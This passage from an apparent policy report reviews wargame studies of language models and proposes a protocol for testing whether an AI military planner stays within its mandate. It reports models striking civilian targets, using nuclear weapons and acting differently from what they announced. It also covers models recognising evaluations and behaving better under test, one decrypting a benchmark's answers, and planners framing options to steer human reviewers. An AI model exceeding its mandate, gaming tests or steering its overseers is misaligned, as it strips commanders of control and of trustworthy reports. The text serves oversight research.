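Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a game that later researchers have adapted. Eight copies of the same model each governed a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could take up to three of 27 available actions and send any number of messages. The actions ranged from diplomatic visits and trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base. Each game started from either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the team ran each simulation ten times.

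All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Most did so even from the neutral start, and they tended to arm against one another. In rare cases, a nation used nuclear weapons. To compare models, Rivera and colleagues scored each action by severity and added up the scores. The total shows how aggressive a nation became, but not how often it used economic measures instead of military ones.

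The same year, *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with people. In the study, 107 national security experts in 21 teams played through a fictional crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated similar teams, in 80 games for each version of the instructions. In the first move, each team recommended when a US carrier group could open fire and how to use a new AI weapon. Before the second move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team recommended a response.

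The options for that response covered most of a government's powers, including diplomacy, military action, economic punishment, economic incentives, information operations, cyber operations, and intelligence collection at home and abroad. Both models chose economic incentives more often than the experts did, and they also favored a surge in defense production. Of the 21 options across both moves, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8.

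Lamparth and colleagues scored a team's aggressiveness by counting its aggressive actions and subtracting its de-escalatory ones. An information operation and an invasion both counted as one aggressive action, while economic incentives counted as de-escalatory. A planner that replaced an invasion with a secret press campaign would keep the same score. If it also offered the rival unauthorized trade concessions, its aggressiveness score would fall.

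### Economic and informational moves on later menus

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* adapts the 2024 design to an air war among six nations. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations of 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn in addition to messages. Fifteen of the 30 options are strikes on particular kinds of target. The only economic option is a package of targeted sanctions and export controls. The results omit it because they cover only strikes on civilian sites and on sites with both civilian and military uses.

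In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders secretly chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Two options were economic: limited sanctions with a freeze on some assets, and comprehensive sanctions with financial isolation.

| Study | Options | Economic | Informational | Social | How often models chose the economic and informational options |
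|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | 21 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Economic incentives more often than experts |
| *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not counted |
| Payne | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Grouped with other moves below the nuclear level |

The rules of a game can also discourage economic moves. Payne allowed one move per turn, so a leader who imposed sanctions could not also move troops. Territory then shifted toward the side that had chosen the more escalatory option, by an amount that depended on the gap between the two choices, so a leader who answered a ground assault with sanctions would lose territory. Models that rarely chose sanctions under these rules might still use them freely in a real plan, where sanctions and patrols can run at the same time.

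None of the three games' menus includes a social option, such as enlisting foreign dockworkers, so the models could not choose one.

### Civilian targets and nuclear weapons

All three models in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* struck purely civilian targets. Llama 3.1 did so in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. These results differed little whether the instructions placed the war in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

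Civilian strikes became more common as the war went on. On average, 2.5% of simulations had a civilian strike in each of the first four turns, compared with 25.3% in each of the last five. A staff that asks its AI planner for a single draft at the start of a simulated crisis could miss behavior that appears only after several rounds of fighting.

The study acknowledges that offering so many strikes on the menu may have encouraged aggression. The civilian options included a hospital, a school and a refugee camp, and a model might pick such a target from a list but never propose it unprompted. The rates therefore show that these models did not reliably reject unlawful options they were offered, but they are weaker evidence of what the models would propose in their own plans.

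At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of Payne's games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when the game's random accidents made GPT-5.2's already extreme choices more severe. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, even when losing.

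GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won 75%. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, such as a plot to overthrow the government, so the deadline may not account for the whole change. But the strait mandate also has a 30-day deadline, and a planner that stays within its limits in an open-ended exercise may not do so as that deadline approaches.

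### Announced moves and actual moves

In Payne's wargames, each model played a leader who publicly signaled its intentions every turn and then chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. GPT-5.2's actions were close to its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%.

At low levels of conflict, Claude's action matched its signal 84% of the time, but once it moved to nuclear threats and beyond, it usually did more than it had announced. For instance, when it chose an action in the middle range, the action exceeded the signal 70% of the time. Its opponents could see its recent signals and actions side by side, but they did not adjust.

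GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced. In one game it signaled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. Its opponent then predicted another conventional move, citing GPT-5.2's record of empty threats. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack.

These gaps do not measure how often models are dishonest toward a principal, because the rules invited the models to bluff and the bluffs were aimed at an enemy. In private, the models explained what they were doing, sometimes frankly. Still, the games show that models can announce one plan and follow another over many turns, and that a good record on minor matters does not guarantee a good record on major ones. An overseer who spot-checks a planner's summaries against its detailed orders should therefore include the most consequential steps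 as well as a random sample.

### Economic choices in cooperative language

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) avoided the shortage of economic moves by requiring players to make one. The study used four exercises that instructors had written for students in the United States. The exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. In every round, each player had to choose one economic or hybrid measure, one security or intelligence measure and one political or diplomatic measure, with three to six options for each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus.

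The rules required a third of the choices to be economic, so the results can show which economic measures a model prefers, but not whether it would use any without being asked. Solopova and colleagues compared preferences by looking at the words in the titles of the chosen options. ChatGPT, Gemini and the students leaned toward aligning their economic policies with those of partners, while Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned toward sanctions and interventions in supply chains.

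In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of 63 decisions. Agreement fell to between 16% and 33% of 45 decisions in the second round. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex. Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation. Under the published instructions, a model decides both rounds in one answer, whereas the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again.

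All six models chose more severe measures in the second round, but they mostly gave stability, coordination and reducing risk as their reasons and rarely made openly adversarial arguments. Solopova and colleagues conclude that every model reasons in a broadly cooperative way.

That conclusion depends on how the researchers sorted the arguments. The most common type, the main argument in 34% to 38% of explanations, covers both avoiding escalation and deterring an adversary. Their scheme lists it under strategic reasoning, not cooperation. Working with allies and institutions was the main argument in only 12% to 16% of explanations. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and people checked a subset.

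The finding about tone is more secure. A model can present a freeze on a rival's assets as a contribution to regional stability, and it could do the same for a dockworkers' boycott. Software that searches a planner's explanations for hostile language would flag neither. A cooperative tone also does not show that the model chose a measure for the sake of cooperation, since its stated reasons can leave out what influenced it.

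### Prompts that reduce escalation

Small changes to the instructions can make a model much less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the 2024 game from its neutral start with Mistral-7B, a small open model, playing it ten times with each change.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
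| Less random wording (temperature 0.5) | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness (temperature 0.01) | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think first about balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think first about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The temperature setting controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by about 8%, much less than the changes in the table did. Nuclear attacks disappeared with the instruction to think about de-escalation, but they had already been rare, at 0.08 per nation per game, or about six in the ten original games.

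Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature when such simple measures work so well. Their evidence comes from one small model. As they acknowledge, the game also does not measure whether a nation achieved its objectives, so a model could get a low score by accomplishing nothing.

An instruction to avoid escalation could even backfire for a staff with a limited mandate. The planner may replace a patrol with pressure on insurers or supplied news stories because these seem less likely to start a fight. The plan would then score lower on escalation but fall outside the mandate.

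The measures a model chooses may also depend on the country it represents. Elbaum and Panter describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which seven models answered questions about 400 diplomatic and military scenarios. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. A test with invented nations may therefore underestimate how aggressively a planner behaves when it is told it is working for a real navy.

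### The language of the prompt

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models are far less likely to recommend a nuclear attack in Japanese than in English. Each of nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a contest with a rival over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and the instructions said that its leaders expected to win. The model chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Levels 0 to 5 covered diplomatic and economic actions, and 10 was a nuclear launch that guaranteed victory. The results count only choices of 10.

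Each model had 30 runs in each combination of three situations and four languages. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing and could win only by launching, the rates were close, at 97% in English and 90% in Japanese.

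Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also launched less often in Japanese than in English in every situation where they launched in English at all. Gemini Pro 3.1 did so only when Alpha was winning, with its rate falling from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. Its rate in that situation was 100% in French and Portuguese, so English did not always have the highest launch rate. The other five models launched in most runs regardless of language.

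The language Claude Sonnet reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. Touchent repeated the situation in which Alpha was winning, with an added instruction to write all analysis in a particular language.

| Language of the question | Language of the reasoning | Launches |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

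The instruction to analyze in English raised the launch rate for an English question from 40% to 93%. Instructions to think first had reduced escalation in the Mistral experiment, but there the model was told to consider risk or de-escalation, whereas Touchent's instruction was only to analyze. Asking a planner to think harder is evidently not a safeguard unless it is also told what to think about.

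Moral vocabulary may explain part of the effect. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics, but Claude Sonnet often raised them in Japanese and less often in English. In the English runs where Alpha was winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The model wrote its reasoning and its choice together, so the moral terms may not have caused the restraint.

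Touchent used an artificial setup, presenting the choice as a move in a board game, because some models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. Still, if Japanese, French and American officers share a planner, the overseer should repeat each test in all three languages and check both the language the model reasons in and the language it answers in.

### Objectives or training data

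Researchers disagree about why models escalate. In September 2026, League and Dawson reported a few runs in which nuclear use occurred after they told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They attribute the escalation to the objectives a game gives its players. Panda and Reddie attribute it to the training data. Payne raises a similar possibility, noting that models have learned from a large body of Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

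League and Dawson's runs cannot settle the matter, because they changed the model's instructions but not its training data. If nuclear use follows a new objective, the objective evidently contributed, but a model trained on different books might have pursued the same objective with a blockade. The runs are also so few that nuclear use could first appear under the new objective purely by chance. If a model uses nuclear weapons in 10% of games under either objective, there is a 59% chance that five games will pass without nuclear use.

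Other games suggest that both explanations are partly right. In Touchent, every model was told that its leaders expected to win, and Claude Sonnet's choices still changed with the language, which suggests that associations from training matter. Sonnet's launch rate in English was 97% when Alpha was losing and 40% when it was winning, so the situation mattered too.

The training that developers do after pretraining may also affect how much a model escalates. GPT-4-Base, which had not gone through the usual training on human feedback, escalated more than the other models in the 2024 game. Payne suspects that this kind of training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, but he cannot confirm it without access to OpenAI's methods.

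A staff can reword the objective it gives a planner, even though it can't change the planner's training data. "Keep the strait open for 30 days" and "settle the dispute over the strait on our terms" might look similar to a busy officer, but the second has no obvious stopping point, and many more measures would serve it. Running the planner with both versions would show how much the wording matters for that planner, even if nobody knows why.

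### Players with nearly unlimited authority

The larger difficulty for an overseer is that these games seldom limit the player's authority. In the 2024 game, each model made military and foreign policy decisions for a nation. The instructions in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* likewise make the model its nation's "decision authority" on both. Payne's models played national leaders. Imposing sanctions is usually within a president's powers but is outside a naval staff's, so the same choice could be ordinary in the game and outside the mandate in the staff's plan.

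Some players in the wildfire exercise, such as the American Red Cross and a power company, have narrow powers. But they too chose from prepared options, so the exercise tested which measures they preferred, not whether they would exceed their roles.

Lamparth and colleagues came closest to testing a mandate. Their briefing listed the president's three priorities in order: protect the lives of American service members, minimize damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. They also ran the game without the list and compared the choices.

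The priorities made both models more likely to shoot in the first move. With the list, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often, by about one game in six. GPT-4 became less likely to recommend holding fire until the president approved, by about one game in four. The models may have been following the list sensibly, since it put protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last. But the result is a warning about mandates that consist only of priorities, because a model can use the first priority to justify a measure that the third was supposed to discourage, and the list does not specify who has to approve it. In the second move, where the economic and informational options appeared, the list made no significant difference.

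### Measures that no menu lists

A model cannot choose a measure that is missing from a fixed menu. If it would otherwise have proposed raising the rival's insurance premiums, it has to pick something else, perhaps sanctions, and the researcher records a preference for sanctions. A menu can also introduce an idea that the model would not have had, as may have happened with the civilian targets. So even an accurate count of economic choices could overestimate or underestimate how often a planner would propose economic measures in free prose.

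Menus also omit details that determine whether a measure is authorized. The game with 107 experts lists "information operations" as a single option, without specifying whether the audience is foreign or American or whether the government conceals its role. Under American law, both points affect who may approve the operation. GPT-4 chose domestic intelligence collection more often than GPT-3.5 did, by about 25 percentage points, but the option doesn't specify which agency would collect what information, or about whom.

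Games in which models write their own recommendations reveal whom a measure targets. In the Taiwan Strait game that Jaffer and Jones described, GPT-4 wrote its own, so an overseer could see that its communications campaign was aimed partly at the American public. If GPT-4 had chosen from a menu, the campaign would have appeared only as an information operation. But a single game can't show how often models propose such measures.

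Games with menus have also produced a lot of free text that researchers could search. Rivera and colleagues let nations write messages and private reasoning, and published their data. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, which is also public. The text sometimes states limits that the chosen option lacks. For example, when GPT-5.2 chose its campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, it wrote that the strikes would avoid population centers, although the option included no such restriction.

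Overseers could search these records for economic, informational and social measures that were not on the menu, such as a plan to win over the rival's business leaders. They would probably undercount such measures, because a model's reasoning is likely to stay close to a list of 30 options it has just been given. The search would still show, with little work, which unlisted measures come up, and a staff could add those to the forbidden actions in its own tests.

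## Designing a wargame that tests compliance with a mandate

To find out how often a planner exceeds its mandate, an overseer needs a game in which the player has limited authority but can propose any measure. The protocol proposed below is not an established test. It applies methods from AI benchmarks and military wargaming to the strait.

### Writing the mandate and the scenario

The staff first writes the planner's instructions, which should look like a real tasking order. The instructions give the goal and the permitted measures (escorts, patrols and messages through the foreign ministry). The planner may suggest any other measure only in a separate request, and the plan must work without it. If the instructions omitted this rule, the staff could not tell whether a planner that mentions a boycott is offering an idea or exceeding its mandate.

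The planner writes its plan in prose and then fills in the six-field record for each step. It gets no menu of moves, but careless background material can suggest moves just as a menu would. An intelligence report about angry dockworkers, for example, practically gives the planner the idea of the boycott. The scenario could instead mention that most of the rival's exports pass through three foreign ports and leave the planner to decide whether that matters.

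### Making both routes work

If the permitted measures cannot keep the strait open, the game tests only how a planner handles impossible orders. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, applies the practices of wargame referees to AI evaluations. He recommends showing before any run that the model can succeed without the behavior being tested, because otherwise researchers may steer it toward that behavior and then report that the model chose it. An officer can check this by writing a plan that uses only permitted measures and running it through the game's rules. If that plan restores normal traffic by day 20, the rules could let an unauthorized boycott do so by day 8, making the boycott a tempting shortcut.

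The game should continue after shipping traffic returns to normal. Zhang and colleagues let agents carry on after completing a task, without telling them it was complete, so that any later overstepping would be visible. If a planner adds a boycott once ships are passing safely, it can no longer justify the boycott as necessary.

### Deciding whether a move works

In a game with a fixed menu of moves, the rules can specify the result of each one, but free-form moves need a referee to decide what happens. Wargamers call this adjudication. The US Air Force's WarMatrix system uses AI to speed up wargame analysis but keeps human judgment central to adjudication, according to Air Combat Command.

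Epstein measured how consistently AI models adjudicate player actions. He took 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise, kept the original die rolls, and had Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decide again whether each action succeeded. Rerunning the same model changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when a rulebook set the difficulty and the model could only adjust it, and 14% to 16% when the model set the difficulty itself. Switching to the other model instead of rerunning the same one raised the share of changed outcomes by about 3 percentage points, but nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

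Totals can hide these changes. When a panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, the number of successes rose by only 8 because most reversals cancelled out. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and every second run changed how often it appeared.

Epstein studied one exercise and measured consistency, not accuracy, but his results still support using a rulebook for the strait game and the same die rolls in runs the staff intends to compare. The rulebook should assign odds to each kind of measure without relying on the planner's claims. The rulebook in Epstein's exercise started from the player's own estimate and added a bonus when the player listed more advantages than drawbacks. Under that rule, a planner could improve a boycott's chances just by listing more advantages.

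The planner's first draft does not depend on any ruling, so the staff can check whether it is authorized before the referee acts. Rulings can influence later drafts. For example, a harsh ruling that removes two of the planner's escorts may push it toward the boycott.

### Labeling each step

Two people and a reviewing model then label each step independently, recording its channel and whether the mandate covers it. They may answer "unclear." The version of the game that produced the plan should be hidden from all three.

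If off-mandate steps are rare, a simple percentage makes the coders look more reliable than they are. Suppose an officer and the reviewing model each flag 30 of 600 steps, but only 15 of those steps are the same. They agree on 570 steps, or 95%. Two coders who each flagged 5% of the steps at random would already agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

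Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The staff should also report the raw counts, because these show that two-thirds of the flagged steps were flagged by only one coder.

The overlap between coders also gives a rough estimate of how many steps they all missed. Suppose the officers find 24 genuine off-mandate steps, the reviewing model finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. If their misses are independent, the total is about 24 × 20 / 16 = 30. The two lists contain 28 different steps, so about two are missing from both.

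Shared blind spots make that estimate too low. If neither the officers nor the model recognizes a quiet request to banks as economic pressure, it will appear on neither list, and the estimate will not account for it. The planner and the reviewing model may also share habits. Epstein cites research in which AI judges favored their own writing, and other work in which panels of models from different developers were less biased than a single large judge. The reviewing model should therefore come from a different developer than the planner.

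The staff also cannot rely on the reviewing model to ask for help with hard cases. Epstein's panel members could answer that they were not sure, but none did so in 1,511 rulings. Wide disagreement within the panel did not predict which rulings would depart from the rulebook either. Besides sampling the steps that nobody flagged, officers can insert off-mandate steps of their own into finished plans and count how many the reviewing model catches.

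### Changing one feature at a time

The game has four features that the staff can switch between runs:

| Feature | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Goal and permitted measures | Goal only |
| Goal | "Keep traffic moving as far as possible" | "No merchant ship may be turned back" |
| Deadline | 30 days | Until further orders |
| Superior | An admiral answers questions | The admiral is out of contact |

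Two runs are matched if they differ in only one feature. Payne's games with and without deadlines were not matched. "Keep the strait open at any cost" would be a poor wording for the absolute version of the goal, since a planner could reasonably read it as permission to use more measures.

The runs without a mandate test whether the scenario leads the planner to suggest measures outside the usual mandate. Coders apply that mandate to these plans, although the planner never saw it. If the planner suggests nothing outside the mandate even in these runs, its compliance in the others is weak evidence that it obeys limits, because it may simply not have come up with a measure such as a boycott.

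The admiral can follow a script, approving permitted measures, refusing others and volunteering nothing. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, real principals may change their minds, give inconsistent instructions or respond to how an agent frames a request. A few extra runs could therefore include an admiral who carelessly approves the insurance step. The step would still be outside the mandate, and a good planner would point this out.

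The goal, deadline and superior each have two versions, which makes eight combinations. With 50 runs of each combination, the staff gets 400 plans and can test each feature by comparing 200 plans with the other 200. Testing the features separately would take 800 runs, with 200 of a basic version and 200 of each of the three variations. Running each combination another 25 times without the mandate adds 200 runs to the original 400, for a total of 600.

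Combining the features can also reveal whether the effect of one depends on another. For example, a deadline might matter only when the admiral is out of contact. The average over all 400 plans would understate that effect, so the staff should also compare plans with and without a deadline in the out-of-contact runs alone, although this leaves only 100 plans in each group.

### What to count

Three measures cover most of what a principal needs to know: the share of plans with at least one off-mandate step, the share that succeed without one, and the share in which the planner identifies an off-mandate measure and asks for authority to use it. Here is an invented result for the deadline:

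| Measure | No deadline (200 plans) | 30-day deadline (200 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-mandate step in the plan | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Success without an off-mandate step | 150 (75%) | 130 (65%) |
| Separate request for authority | 24 (12%) | 10 (5%) |

In this example, the deadline doubles the violation rate, and the planner asks for permission less often. The same plan can count as both a violation and a request for permission if the planner asks about the insurers but puts the news stories in the main plan without asking.

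The difference in violations is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17. The staff should name its main comparison before the first run, because four features and three measures give 12 possible comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and no feature had any effect, there would still be about a 46% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level.

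### How many runs are enough

Suppose a planner includes an off-mandate step in a share *p* of its plans. The chance of seeing at least one such plan in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a rate of 5%, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The same formula shows how little a short clean record proves:

| Runs, all without a violation | Highest violation rate still plausible |
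|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a planner completes 21 runs without violating its mandate, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is about 13%. A planner that violates its mandate in 13% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 21 without a violation. For larger numbers of runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit.

Comparing two versions usually takes more runs than finding a single violation. With 200 runs of each version, the staff has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 10% to 20%. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% as reliably, it needs about 430 runs of each.

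Turns within a game do not count as extra runs. A planner that proposes a boycott on the third turn will probably keep it on the fourth, and one unlucky ruling can affect everything that follows. Payne's 21 games contained 329 turns. If 329 independent turns had no violations, the rate per turn would be at most about 0.9%. But if all the turns in a game were either clean or not, the 329 turns would be worth no more than 21, and the limit would be 13%. The effective number of turns is roughly

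*n*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the total number of turns, *m* is the average number per game and *ρ* is the correlation between turns in the same game. With a correlation of 0.5, the 329 turns would be worth about 40, for a limit of about 7%.

The simplest solution is to count each game once, according to whether any of its plans contained an off-mandate step. Epstein calculated his confidence intervals by resampling whole games for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues likewise based their test of harmful consequences on 91 pairs of tasks, not on the thousands of runs those pairs produced.

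Even 300 separate games set in the strait provide little evidence of how the assistant would behave in a border dispute or a cyberattack. The staff should spread its runs over several crises and report the rate for each.

### When the planner recognizes the test

A planner that recognizes that it is in a wargame may follow its mandate more carefully than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. If given one of each, the models would pick out the test about 76% to 89% of the time. The newest model from each of the three leading developers outperformed the others in its family.

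Models often recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for version 4.5, but it raised the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Wargame staff who searched the planner's reasoning for words such as "test" would have concluded that the newer model was less likely to suspect one.

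Tools that examine a model's internal activity cannot yet reliably detect when it recognizes an evaluation without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of tools on the model's activity before the symbol appeared, and none could reliably predict it.

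The format of the game may matter. Donnelly's model marked nearly all of its answers to one set of multiple-choice exam questions, but almost none of its work in two sets of agent tasks. This difference is mildly encouraging for a wargame that looks like staff work. But the original model voiced suspicions in 13.5% of runs in one of those agent sets, so the symbol probably missed some cases.

Recognizing the wargame as a test matters only if it changes what the planner does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

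The newest models may be more sensitive to being told that a task is a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a task in which models tend to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

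Anthropic's own audits offer similar but inconclusive evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers with access to Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much those choices changed, or whether they became better or worse.

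The staff can repeat peralice's experiment by telling the planner in half the runs that the game measures its compliance. If off-mandate steps are much rarer in those runs, the planner behaves better when told it is being tested, and even the other runs may understate its usual rate. If the rate stays the same, being tested may not affect the planner's behavior, or the planner may have recognized the game in every run.

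Building scenarios from old tasking orders and sending them through the software that officers normally use should make the planner less likely to recognize the wargame as a test. To check, the staff can ask fresh copies of the planner to distinguish transcripts of the game from transcripts of real planning sessions. Both sets should come from the same model, because in EvalDetectBench, which model wrote a transcript affected whether other models took it for a test. The staff also need to tune the wording of the question for each model they ask, since wording that worked well with one model could produce results little better than chance with another.

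A planner with internet access might also find the wargame's materials online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. The staff should keep the scenario, the scoring rules and the list of off-mandate measures off any network the planner can search.

### Sensitivity to wording

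Testing only one wording of the mandate can make the results look more general than they are. Touchent's nuclear experiment showed how much an instruction about the language of analysis can change a model's choices, and "use only escorts" may affect a model differently from "you may use escorts." The staff should write perhaps ten versions of the mandate, have an officer confirm that all ten permit the same measures, and divide the runs among the versions.

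An average across wordings is not enough to show how the planner behaves. If it exceeds its mandate in 2% of runs under nine wordings and 60% under the tenth, the overall rate is 7.8%, which doesn't match the rate under any of them. The tenth wording is the most useful finding, because the staff can check whether its real orders contain the same phrase.

### Societies that react unrealistically

Someone also has to decide how dockworkers, insurers and newspaper readers respond to the planner's measures. Their reactions are much harder to model than a frigate's speed, so a rulebook for them is mostly guesswork, and an AI referee may overestimate the planner's chances of success. In Epstein's exercise, players gave their actions a 58.5% chance of success on average, but every AI referee put the average between 67% and 77%. The rulebook's average was similar, at about 74%, so replacing the AI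 with fixed rules would not have corrected this.

Unrealistic reactions affect the three measures differently. The simulated dockworkers' response does not affect whether the first draft contains a boycott, but it does affect later drafts, because a planner that sees a boycott succeed at once has a reason to try another. The staff can test this by running versions of the game in which a boycott works quickly, ends without effect or provokes the rival into seizing a ship. If the planner keeps proposing boycotts after they backfire, it is probably not choosing them for their results.

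Officers who watch the game also need to know that its designers deliberately made the boycott work by day 8. Otherwise they may leave believing that a boycott is the fastest way to open a real strait.

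## Human review of machine-made plans

A staff can learn from wargames how often its planner exceeds the mandate, but in a live operation people still have to find the unauthorized steps in each draft plan.

### From the draft to the decision

Suppose the planner sends a draft plan for the strait with sixty steps, three of which fall outside the mandate. A staff officer checks the draft and asks a legal adviser about the steps that worry her. The officer then condenses the draft into a briefing, and the admiral chooses among three courses of action.

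| Reviewer | Usually sees | Can notice | Can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff officer | The full draft | Missing ships, impossible timings, odd steps | Options the planner left out; legal limits outside her field |
| Legal adviser | The steps the staff asks about | Unlawful steps; steps with no legal basis | Steps nobody asked about; lawful measures the admiral never permitted |
| Admiral | A summary comparing the options | Measures he never meant to permit | Steps that the summary absorbed |

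The admiral knows best what he meant to permit, but he sees the least detail of the plan. A step such as "Ask dockworkers to refuse the rival's cargo" may appear in his briefing as "supporting measures ashore." The staff can reduce this risk by copying word for word into the briefing every step that is not on the permitted list. The legal adviser should also read the version that will become orders.

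### How the planner shapes the choice

Before an officer opens the draft plan, the AI planner has already selected the options she will compare. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software can "structure the decision space before the human enters it."

In the strait scenario, the planner could omit the plan that uses only escorts, patrols and ministry messages. It could also list that plan last, or label it "minimal response" and the unauthorized insurance step "market-based deterrence." Each choice would make the insurance step more attractive without any false statement. The omission is the hardest to notice because nothing on the page shows that a plan is missing.

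Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that ranking, framing and narrowing information constrains independent judgment. Neither they nor Rosen and Anderson-Samways offer measurements, so the size of the effect on military planners remains unknown. A staff could measure it by giving officers the same three plans in random order, swapping the labels for half the officers, and comparing their choices.

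### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from software.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, similar in age and education to the cadets, who had done the same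 task in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The adjustment matters because cadets scored 77% in practice and the public 52%, barely better than guessing, so the public had more reason to rely on advice.

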